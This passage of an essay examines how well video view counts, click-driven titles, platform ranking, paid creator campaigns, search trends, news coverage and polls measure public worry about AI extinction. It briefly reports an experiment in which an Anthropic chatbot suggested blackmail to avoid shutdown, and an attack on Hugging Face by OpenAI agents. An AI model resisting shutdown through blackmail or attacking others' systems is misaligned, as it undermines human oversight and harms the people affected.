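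The most important objection for Hinton's interviews concerns the 33%. The creator's own most popular podcasts averaged 12%, whereas a good 12-minute video of his reached about 40%. People are generally less likely to finish something long. The difference is large when applied to a 90-minute interview with 12 million views, roughly the length and reported audience of the Diary of a CEO episode:

| Assumed share watched | Minutes per view | Total viewer-minutes |
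|---|---|---|
| 33% | 29.7 | 356 million |
| 12% | 10.8 | 130 million |

The choice between the two percentages changes the total by a factor of 2.75. Neither comes from The Diary of a CEO, which has far more subscribers than the creator's podcast and may hold people for longer. But if 12% is about right, the average viewer of Hinton's hour-and-a-half episode watched for only about a minute longer than the average viewer of the half-hour AI 2027 video. The total would also be close to the 126 million viewer-minutes for Hinton's 13-minute segment on 60 Minutes, assuming the segment drew the programme's average audience of 9.68 million.

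The choice also affects which warning people heard. The Diary of a CEO's chapter list has Hinton starting on the dangers of AI at about four minutes, cyberattacks at 12, home-made viruses at 16, and how to stop AI from taking over at just past 30. A person who watched from the beginning and stopped after 11 minutes would have heard a general warning but none of the later chapters. By 30 minutes, she would have heard about many ways for people to misuse AI, but not yet reached the chapter on preventing a takeover. Some viewers skip to the parts that interest them, and the introduction may mention extinction, but 12 million views doesn't mean that 12 million people heard Hinton's case about loss of control.

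The creator took his criticism further in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, repeating a commenter's point that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch had replied that longer viewing is more likely to lead to action, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video that lasted a minute or less. Both could be right, since a long interview may do more for the few who are ready to act while adding little to most people's awareness. For a national poll, though, the number of people who watched is essential, and viewer-minutes don't show it. A total of 60 million viewer-minutes could come from 60 million people watching for one minute each or one million watching for an hour.

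The creator would rather count what viewers do. A small channel, Siliconversations, made a video to persuade people to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. He believes, from talking to the people involved, that a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views, at least 17 times as many, led to far fewer emails through the same tool.

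### How far 12 million views could move a poll

A view count can at least set a limit on what an interview's own viewers could do to national opinion. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. Suppose that every one of the 12 million views came from a different American adult. The interview would then have reached 12 / 270, or about 4.4% of them. Its direct effect on a poll would be

change in share worried = 0.044 × (share of viewers who became worried − share who stopped worrying).

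The term in brackets can be at most 1, which would require every viewer to be unworried beforehand and worried afterwards. Even then, the national figure would rise by 4.4 percentage points. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about that much by chance alone.

Any realistic effect would be much smaller, as in the earlier invented example, where an interview that reached 2% of adults raised the national figure by at most 0.4 points. The assumption about the audience is also very generous, because an English-language interview on YouTube has viewers in many countries and some of the views are repeats. However, the count leaves out people who listened in a podcast app or watched on someone else's screen. They could raise the limit somewhat, but they would change the conclusion only if there were many millions of them in the United States.

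This limit does not apply to news coverage or conversation. A person who reads a headline about the interview, sees a clip on another platform or hears about it from her sister adds nothing to the 12 million views. If each of the 12 million viewers told two American adults who had not seen it, word of the interview would reach 36 million people, or about 13% of adults. A national news bulletin could add millions more.

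Suppose worry about AI rose by ten points in the months after a famous interview. The interview's YouTube viewers could account for at most 4.4 of those points, and probably less than one. The rest would have to come from people who encountered the warning elsewhere, or from unrelated events such as layoffs or a cyberattack.

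## Why warnings draw large audiences

Many people may watch warnings about AI because they are already worried, but a large audience can have other causes. Producers choose titles that attract clicks, platforms recommend posts that they expect people to react to, and campaign groups pay creators to cover the subject. A small number of very active users write most of the comments, so the audience may look more alarmed than it is.

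### Titles that attract clicks

Hinton's interview on The Diary of a CEO has appeared under two titles, "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" and "They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them!" Neither fits the facts well. Hinton told the Guardian in November 2026 that "we're still in control", and nobody seems to have silenced him, since by June 2025 he had already given his warning on 60 Minutes and in his first call as a Nobel laureate.

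Producers sometimes try several titles to find out which works best. A YouTube tool shows different viewers up to three titles and thumbnails for a video and reports which version led to the most viewing time. This helps producers choose a version that people will watch, but it doesn't measure whether anyone was worried.

The best evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, a website whose headlines made it very popular in the early 2010s. It ran experiments in which it showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many people clicked. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million showings. Since each experiment compared headlines for one story, the story's subject could not explain a difference in clicks.

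The researchers scored each headline using a dictionary of positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 showings. If the same effect held for YouTube titles, adding three negative words to a title would raise its views from 11.2 million to 12 million.

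In these experiments, words associated with fear slightly lowered the click rate, contrary to the common idea that fear attracts clicks and to Robertson and colleagues' own prediction. Words associated with sadness raised it, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and reading is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, a later study, is consistent with these emotions mattering more for sharing, though it concerns negative news in general. A frightening clip of Hinton could therefore spread widely even if a frightening headline put some readers off.

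Robertson and colleagues also warn against inferring feelings from clicks. People who prefer headlines with negative words don't necessarily feel worse when they read them. And Upworthy was an unusual site. It presented itself as a source of positive news, and its headlines drew fewer clicks as its style became familiar.

Individual headlines can also perform very differently even when they share the kind of word whose average effect is being measured. Upworthy tested several headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. One ended "It Still Crushed Me" and another called the girl's answer "Incredibly Troubling". Both contained a negative word, but the first had a click rate of 1.10% and the second 0.66%.

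The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), apparently a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes a much bigger difference. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species about AI danger, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. This is Spartz's own account of his success, and the video might have taken off anyway. But if he is right about the cause, the audience grew enormously while the public's opinion of AI stayed the same.

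### How platforms choose what to show

One word could have such a large effect because platforms recommend posts in a way that can make a small early advantage grow. If more people click on a video and keep watching, YouTube is likely to show it to more people, some of whom will also click.

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. For each person and each post, a program estimates the probability of several reactions, gives each reaction a weight and adds the results:

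score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The person then sees the posts with the highest scores first. Twitter, now X, was predicting ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feed ranks posts by expected engagement and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A calm post about AI has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.07. A post saying that AI will kill everyone has a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.13. The warning ranks higher even if most of the expected replies would call it nonsense, so people who reject a warning can help it spread.

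In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the emotions in each tweet, reported how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

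The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, which reflects how much tweets typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| What participants judged | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
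| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm chose angrier political tweets, and users wanted to see them less than the political tweets they would have seen without it. Across all topics, it also chose tweets that expressed more anxiety (by 0.23) and left readers slightly more anxious (by 0.12). When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what each person had said they wanted to see, anger, sadness and anxiety all fell.

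If warnings about AI are like political tweets, some of their audience would rather have seen something else. But Milli and colleagues did not examine tweets about AI separately, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The first column of the table also shows that, across all subjects, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the alternative, so reactions are at least loosely related to what people want.

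Recommendations don't explain every view, either. The studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that viewers of extreme political channels on YouTube often arrived through subscriptions or links on other sites, though many people had feared that YouTube's recommendations were leading them there. Some of Hinton's viewers must also have looked for him or followed a link from a friend.

### Creators and campaigns that receive money

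ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns about the danger of superintelligence, has little audience of its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. It then paid established creators to cover the subject. One sponsored video had 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow had 1.8 million. The audience came mainly from the creators' existing following. To find out whether the subject itself attracted anyone, ControlAI would have to compare the SciShow episode's views with those of other SciShow episodes.

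Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said after the sponsored episode that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". So a presenter can cover the danger without being worried about extinction.

Other groups train creators. Austin Chen, a co-author of the viewer-minute ranking, and a recent graduate founded the Frame Fellowship, which brought 11 creators to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026. It gave them funding, studio space and advice, and required that 60% of what they made there concern AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Chen's co-founder estimates that the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with over 7 million views. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received money or contracts from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and similar organisations.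 The institute alone planned to spend $100,000 a month on such creators. A creator who is good at explaining AI danger can therefore make a living from it, whatever first drew her to the subject.

Plz Don't Kill Us had looser rules. In July 2026 it gave nearly 60 creators a month's free accommodation in Berkeley, and anyone who didn't post a short video by 11:59 each night had to leave. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers tried hard to persuade the creators that their videos need not be about AI. The organisers hoped that creators who built a loyal following on other subjects would be useful allies later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that warns of existential risk, provided part of the money. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, gives the programme's funding goal as $800,000 and names the Survival & Flourishing Fund as another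 backer.

Supporters of the AI industry also pay for attention. The campaign group Build American AI receives money from Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Build American AI described more than 500,000 people on its mailing list as "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, about a dollar per name. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China", so many who signed up may have been thinking more about China than about AI policy.

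A less open campaign ran on X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted for over a year, and concluded that a marketing company called Urban Legend had probably paid them. Most of the linked articles defended the industry, opposed regulation or attacked "AI doomers". Only three took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts disclosed no payment. Model Republic, which has ties to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, based its conclusion on tracking codes in the links rather than on payment records. Urban Legend declined to comment.

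Opponents of light regulation also have large donors. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor when Transformer examined the group. AI companies and leading figures made over $180 million in political donations before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it covers rival campaigns.

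### Informing the public or manufacturing alarm

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says that the public has a "massive awareness gap" about AI and that many people now get their information from online creators. One of the two organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us argues that if companies are gambling with everyone's lives, more people should know about it (ratorthodox, in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*).

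The same essay describes people who campaign about existential risk as "promoters of a kind of mass moral panic". The writer is confident that the danger is real, but uses the phrase as a reminder that people who spread false alarms were confident too. The essay also concedes that videos made for a mass audience will be less careful on average than those from specialists. On this view, an attractive presenter is acceptable if she makes people more willing to listen to an argument, but not if she makes a bad argument more convincing. In practice, a producer would find it hard to get the first effect without the second.

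David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, argues instead that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors spent $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). He has an interest in the dispute, since he later launched an AI super PAC. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a critic from outside the industry, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

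Sacks is right that donors have paid for many of the warnings people see, but it is much harder to show that donors created the public's distrust. If they had, people should be most worried about the danger that donors emphasise. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic funds creators itself, so it had no obvious reason to understate the fear of extinction, although the result helps to justify its work. Campaigns may still have raised that fear from a lower level, and some of their videos are about jobs.

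The timing also limits how much of the audience for warnings the new creator programmes can explain. Hinton appeared on 60 Minutes more than two years before the Frame Fellowship began, and his Diary of a CEO interview came out six months before it. The fellowship's output had fewer views in eight weeks than the 12 million reported for that interview. Hinton's fame and the size of the shows that invited him better explain his audience.

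The size of the mailing list and the view counts of the sponsored videos both depend partly on how much somebody spent. Half a million sign-ups therefore don't show that Americans want light regulation of AI, just as 1.6 million views of a ControlAI video don't show that they fear extinction.

### The few who write most of the comments

People who want to know how viewers reacted to a warning will probably read the comments, but few viewers write any, as the figures for the AI 2027 video showed.

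The imbalance is similar on other platforms. For *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked survey respondents for their Twitter account names and counted what they posted. The most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The typical member of that group posted 138 times a month, compared with twice for the typical user outside it. In a second study that year, Pew found that 10% of users had written 97% of the tweets that mentioned national politics.

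A small group could still be representative if its members resembled everyone else. But people with strong feelings have more reason to write, and a modest difference in motivation can greatly distort the result. Suppose that 30% of the people who watch an interview with Hinton are worried by it, and that a worried viewer is five times as likely to comment as one who is not. Then

share of commenters who are worried = (0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) = 68%.

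Someone reading the comments would conclude that two thirds of viewers were worried, when fewer than a third were. If people who found the interview ridiculous were the most likely to comment, the comments would understate the worry instead. Nobody can tell which has happened without surveying the viewers who didn't comment.

Readers also misjudge how strongly commenters feel. William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing particular tweets, then asked other people to guess from the tweets (*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, 2023). The readers tended to see more outrage than the writers reported, which led them to overestimate how hostile political groups were to each other. The study was about political outrage, but a reader could easily make the same mistake about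 fear, since someone who types "we're all doomed" under a video may be terrified or may be joking.

Some of the most active accounts may not belong to sincere individuals. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link several anonymous accounts to the network around Leading the Future. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. In October 2025 it began arguing constantly with "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI. That account started posting about AI on the same day. If the same people ran both accounts, the apparent argument between a frightened citizen and a sceptic was staged as advertising.

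Comments, shares and sign-ups are poor guides to how worried an audience is. Viewing time is better evidence of interest, because a title or a sponsor can attract people to a video but can't keep them watching. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group on AI risk, has found people willing to listen offline too. He told the Frame Fellowship's audience that when he talks to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers about his work and says, "I think we might all die," they usually ask him to tell them more.

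## Search queries and the volume of news coverage

A view count covers one video. Researchers can use Google searches and news coverage to follow interest in AI danger over several years, including among people who have never watched Hinton.

### How Google calculates search interest

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how interest in a search term has changed since 2004. It doesn't give the number of searches. Google takes a sample of all searches, works out what share of them were for the chosen term, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the graph is 100:

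index = 100 × (share of searches for the term) / (highest share in the period)

The invented figures below show how this can mislead.

| Week | Searches for "AI extinction" | All searches | Searches per million | Index after week 2 | Index after week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 billion | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 1.5 billion | 16 | 80 | 8 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 1 billion | 200 | – | 100 |

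In week 2 the number of searches rises by a fifth, but the index falls by a fifth because people search far more for other things, such as an election. The spike in week 3 then shrinks both earlier values to a tenth of what they were. Someone who saw only the later graph might think hardly anyone had been interested before.

Google's search data is also less reliable for rare phrases. Google shows a zero when too few people have searched for a term, and it adds random noise to protect privacy. It warns that an isolated spike in a rarely used term may be only noise. The sample also changes, and Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons report in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* that researchers who download the same data on different days can get trends that move in opposite directions. This happens mostly with rare terms, and results for common terms over five years or more are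 usually consistent.

### Why "AI" is a poor search term

People search for "AI" often enough to give stable results, but someone who types it into Google may want a chatbot, a picture generator or a share price. "Ai" is also an everyday word in French and Italian. Searches for "AI" could have risen after the release of ChatGPT even if nobody had been worried.

A narrower term such as "AI extinction" misses people who search for "Geoffrey Hinton", "superintelligence" or "will AI kill us". Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem in *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*. In February 2021, "cybersecurity" scored 73 on their graph and "cyber risk" scored 3. They took this as a sign that the world cared more about securing computers than about the risks, but people who fear hackers are unlikely to search for "cyber risk".

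Google Trends also offers "topics", which combine a term with its misspellings, translations and related phrases. Google doesn't publish what each topic includes. When Hölzl and colleagues compared a topic with the single word it was supposed to contain, the topic sometimes scored lower, which should be impossible.

Even a perfect list of terms would not show why people searched. A frightened parent and a student with an essay to write add the same amount to the index. Daniel, the invented voter who heard about Hinton from his sister, might never search, or he might ask a chatbot, which Google Trends wouldn't record. One advantage of search data over surveys is that people have little reason to lie to a search engine. That helps with subjects such as racism, but few people need to hide a fear of AI from an interviewer.

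### Whether searches match surveys

In *Internet search data and issue salience*, the political scientist Jonathan Mellon (2014) compared weekly American searches with answers to Gallup's long-running survey question about the most important problem facing the country. Searches could stand in for the survey on fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but did less well on other issues. Hölzl and colleagues add that Mellon had to choose his search terms carefully, because many that seemed sensible did not follow the survey results.

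In *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, Mellon (2013) pointed out that search data are free, weekly and available for almost every country. But in a passage quoted in the online textbook chapter *Google trends*, he also compared untested search data to a pile of surveys with no information about who had answered them. His warning had little effect. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends up to 2021. About 60% used it to measure how important an issue was to the public, and the large majority of the 360 never tested whether their search terms measured what they were supposed to.

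*Capturing Curiosity* found that searches corresponded with the amount of New York Times coverage of health care, global warming and terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) compared searches for AI with the share of news articles mentioning it in Brazil, the United States and worldwide, and found correlations between 0.908 and 0.939. But both series rose steeply after 2022, and almost any two series that rise together will correlate strongly. People also search for what they have just read about, and journalists write about what people are searching for. So the correlation between searches and coverage doesn't show that either reflects public concern.

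*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American searches for 20 AI-related terms into one index and compared it with the proportion of people who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but it was based on only three surveys. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 61% of the time. The survey question also measured awareness of AI rather than concern about it.

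### Hopes and fears in the news

Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known early study of AI in the news. They collected more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it contained. The concerns included "loss of control", meaning humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and, as a separate category, a "singularity" that harms humanity, for example by replacing or killing people.

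The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

Fast and Horvitz's finding that fear rose depends on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or about eight a year. They counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if just one of the three workers who labeled it had marked that concern. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, 19% of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases.

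The labels don't record who held a fear, either. A paragraph about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's worries, one of the paper's examples, counts the same as one about the worries of ordinary people. Fast and Horvitz nevertheless treated the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion. As a check, they trained a program on the labels and ran it on posts about AI on Reddit from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of loss of control rose there too. This makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper, but people who post about AI on Reddit are hardly typical of the public.

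*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the number of articles about AI increased greatly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that language about danger and risk took up a larger share of them. The study grouped words by the kind of situation they call to mind, so different words for a threat were counted together. Stories about fraud or lost jobs also contain language about danger and risk, so its larger share can't be attributed to coverage of extinction.

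Shares and totals can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI one year, 10 of them about extinction, and 600 the next year, 30 of them about extinction. Extinction's share of AI coverage falls from 10% to 5%, but a regular reader sees three times as many stories about it. The total probably matters more for awareness, while the share is a better guide to what editors think is important about AI.

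To measure search queries or news coverage about existential risk, researchers need a category for it that is separate from other dangers. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a scheme that divides AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Such categories have been slow to develop, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) criticizes studies of AI news for not dealing specifically with AI risks.

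The choice of outlets also affects the result. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses a sample of roughly 12,400 articles from several countries, about 64% of them American. The Guardian supplied 38% of the British articles, and the Times of India 47% of the Indian ones. The Guardian published two interviews with Hinton in the autumn of 2026, so a British sample from those months with the same mix of outlets would partly reflect that newspaper's interest in him.

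### The case that extinction warnings haven't moved the public

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to use search data to judge warnings about extinction from AI. They argue that three years of prominent warnings have not mobilised the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which already favoured that approach.

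The graphs show worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches. On a second graph, searches for "AI suicide" rise far above those for "AI extinction" in August 2025, after news stories about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot before he killed himself. A third graph adds "AI regulation", which stays close to zero until August 2025.

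The graphs support less than the paper claims. The highest point on a graph of a single term is always 100, so the first graph can't show whether searches for "AI extinction" were rare or common. The second can show that they were rarer than searches for "AI suicide", but it flattens the earlier line, as week 3 did in the invented example. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the interest in extinction as growing "albeit from a very low base". Some of the movement may be noise because the phrase is so rare.

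They also dismiss a small rise in "AI extinction" searches in August 2025 as a side effect of the suicide stories. But they date the rise to mid-August and the stories to late August. Unless one of those dates is imprecise, the rise came first and something else caused it.

The number of searches for "AI regulation" is an odd measure of what people want, since few people who favour speed limits search for "speed limits". Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that surveys find broad support for strong regulation of AI. Their better evidence that the public gives AI a low priority is a five-country survey from June 2025, in which people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

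Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first fits their data badly, because people searched in large numbers for a teenager's suicide, which is also a reminder of death. The third fits better, since a parent can easily imagine losing a child. They also use this third explanation to deal with a counterexample, the 1983 television film The Day After, which they credit with changing opinion about nuclear war. They say its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War.

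In October 2025, they also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last.

This is stronger evidence than the searches, because respondents compared several dangers directly and answered questions about acting on them, for instance by signing a petition. But they had to rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average. A badly received line about a chatbot therapist did this to mental health, and a weak line about extinction could have done the same to existential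 risk. The paper's summary says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six.

The test supports the advice to campaigners, because it shows that messages about jobs are more likely to move Americans to act than messages about extinction. It is weaker evidence that the warnings failed, since it doesn't show how many people would worry about extinction today if Hinton and the others had kept quiet.

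### Whether interest in AI danger fades

The May 2023 peak resembles a pattern that the economist Anthony Downs described half a century earlier. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic problems rises and falls in a cycle that has little to do with whether the problems themselves are getting better or worse. He called it the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

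1. Experts know about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also enthusiastic about solving the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest declines. As Simonpoli (2023) explains, some people become discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes required and others get bored, often because a newer issue has come along.
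5. The problem drops into the background, with occasional bursts of interest.

Searches for "AI extinction" fit the decline and the later bursts, but news coverage of AI as a whole does not, because it kept growing. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that coverage of generative AI, which produces text and images, moved with major events. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites similar findings about breakthroughs and policy debates. Because new AI models keep appearing, some of the ups and downs in attention may reflect real changes in AI rather than boredom.

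The same peak can also fit an earlier part of the cycle. In Cahn's summary of Downs, it takes a crisis to bring an issue to the mass public's attention. The 2023 statement was a warning from experts, and nothing had yet gone badly wrong. On that reading, AI was still in the first stage in 2023, and the second could have begun in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Because the theory can place May 2023 at either the beginning or the end of public interest, it doesn't help much in predicting what comes next.

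A brief peak can still have lasting effects. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the theory on American government organisations and found that they were most active during or just after the peak of public concern.

A simple measure of whether interest lasts is

persistence = (level six months later − level before) / (peak − level before).

If searches for a set of phrases rise from 5 to 100, persistence is 0 if they fall back to 5 and 0.2 if they settle at 24. Comparing May 2023 with July 2026 would require putting both on a single graph, because on separate graphs each peak would be 100. In November 2026 it is too early to apply this measure to the Hugging Face attack, because six months from the attack is January 2027.

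The search data in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* end ten months before the attack, so they can't settle the matter either. AI danger stayed in the news that autumn, but each round of stories had its own trigger, such as Coxon's resignation, so the coverage doesn't show lasting interest in one event. If anything, the success of the ballot measures against data centres fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people act on things close to home. Their conclusion would need revising if searches about extinction settled well above the spring 2026 level once the stories had stopped. Even then, it would be wrong only about incidents and might still be right about warnings from scientists.

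## What repeated surveys show about concern

Search data leaves out everyone who worries about AI without looking it up. Pollsters avoid this gap by asking people directly, and several have asked the same question about AI more than once. Such repeated questions are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, but there are enough to check whether concern rose as Hinton's warnings spread.

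### Why a thousand people can speak for a country

People join an audience because something attracts them, whereas a probability sample is selected at random, with every adult having a known probability of selection. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called random telephone numbers. Ruth, the invented viewer who enjoyed Hinton's interview and forgot it, and Daniel, who never watched it but worries a great deal, would have been about equally likely to get a call. A thousand people selected this way therefore give a better picture of the public than 12 million views.

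Random selection also lets pollsters calculate how far a result may be from the truth:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of people interviewed and p is the share who give a particular answer. The design effect allows for the extra uncertainty that comes from weighting, or adjusting a sample to match the population in age, education and so on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults and had a design effect of 1.67. With p at one half, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 such surveys would come within 3.5 points of the true figure. The formula does not include the size of the country. When two surveys of this size are compared, the margin grows to about five points because either can be off, so a change of three or four points may not reflect a real change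 in opinion.

Some polls don't use random selection. YouGov, which has the longest series on extinction, questions volunteers from its panel. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* used a market research company that filled quotas for gender, age, race and region online. Weighting can correct for known characteristics, but not for whatever makes a person volunteer. The resulting bias probably changes little from one poll to the next, so these surveys measure trends better than exact levels. Random samples have a similar weakness, since most people whom pollsters call don't take part.

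### Worry that a question creates

In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 American adults were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". But YouGov had just asked them about AI overtaking human intelligence and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made them more fearful.

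YouGov ran a second poll a few days later to check whether the order of the questions had affected the result. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the mention of "profound risks" to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. The total was again 46%, so the order had made little difference.

Naming a cause affected the answers much more. Early in the second poll, before respondents saw any specific cause, 43% were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about nuclear extinction should also be concerned about extinction in general, so at least 23% of respondents reported concern only once they saw a specific cause. A quarter were even concerned about extinction by alien invasion. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear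 weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. In another survey, YouGov asked whether "a technology" might end the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. Much of the worry about AI may therefore be a general unease that any plausible question would bring out.

Differences between questions can also look like changes in opinion. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for The Argument, an American magazine. YouGov (2026) repeated its extinction question that spring. Two more polls followed in the autumn. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises a Politico poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one for ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos.

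| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |

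Headlines could report figures from about a quarter to nearly two thirds, depending on which answer they cite. The answers are compatible, because someone who agrees with Hinton's 10% estimate could be concerned and call the risk at least moderate, yet still not think extinction likely. Fear of extinction therefore didn't necessarily rise sharply between the June and September polls.

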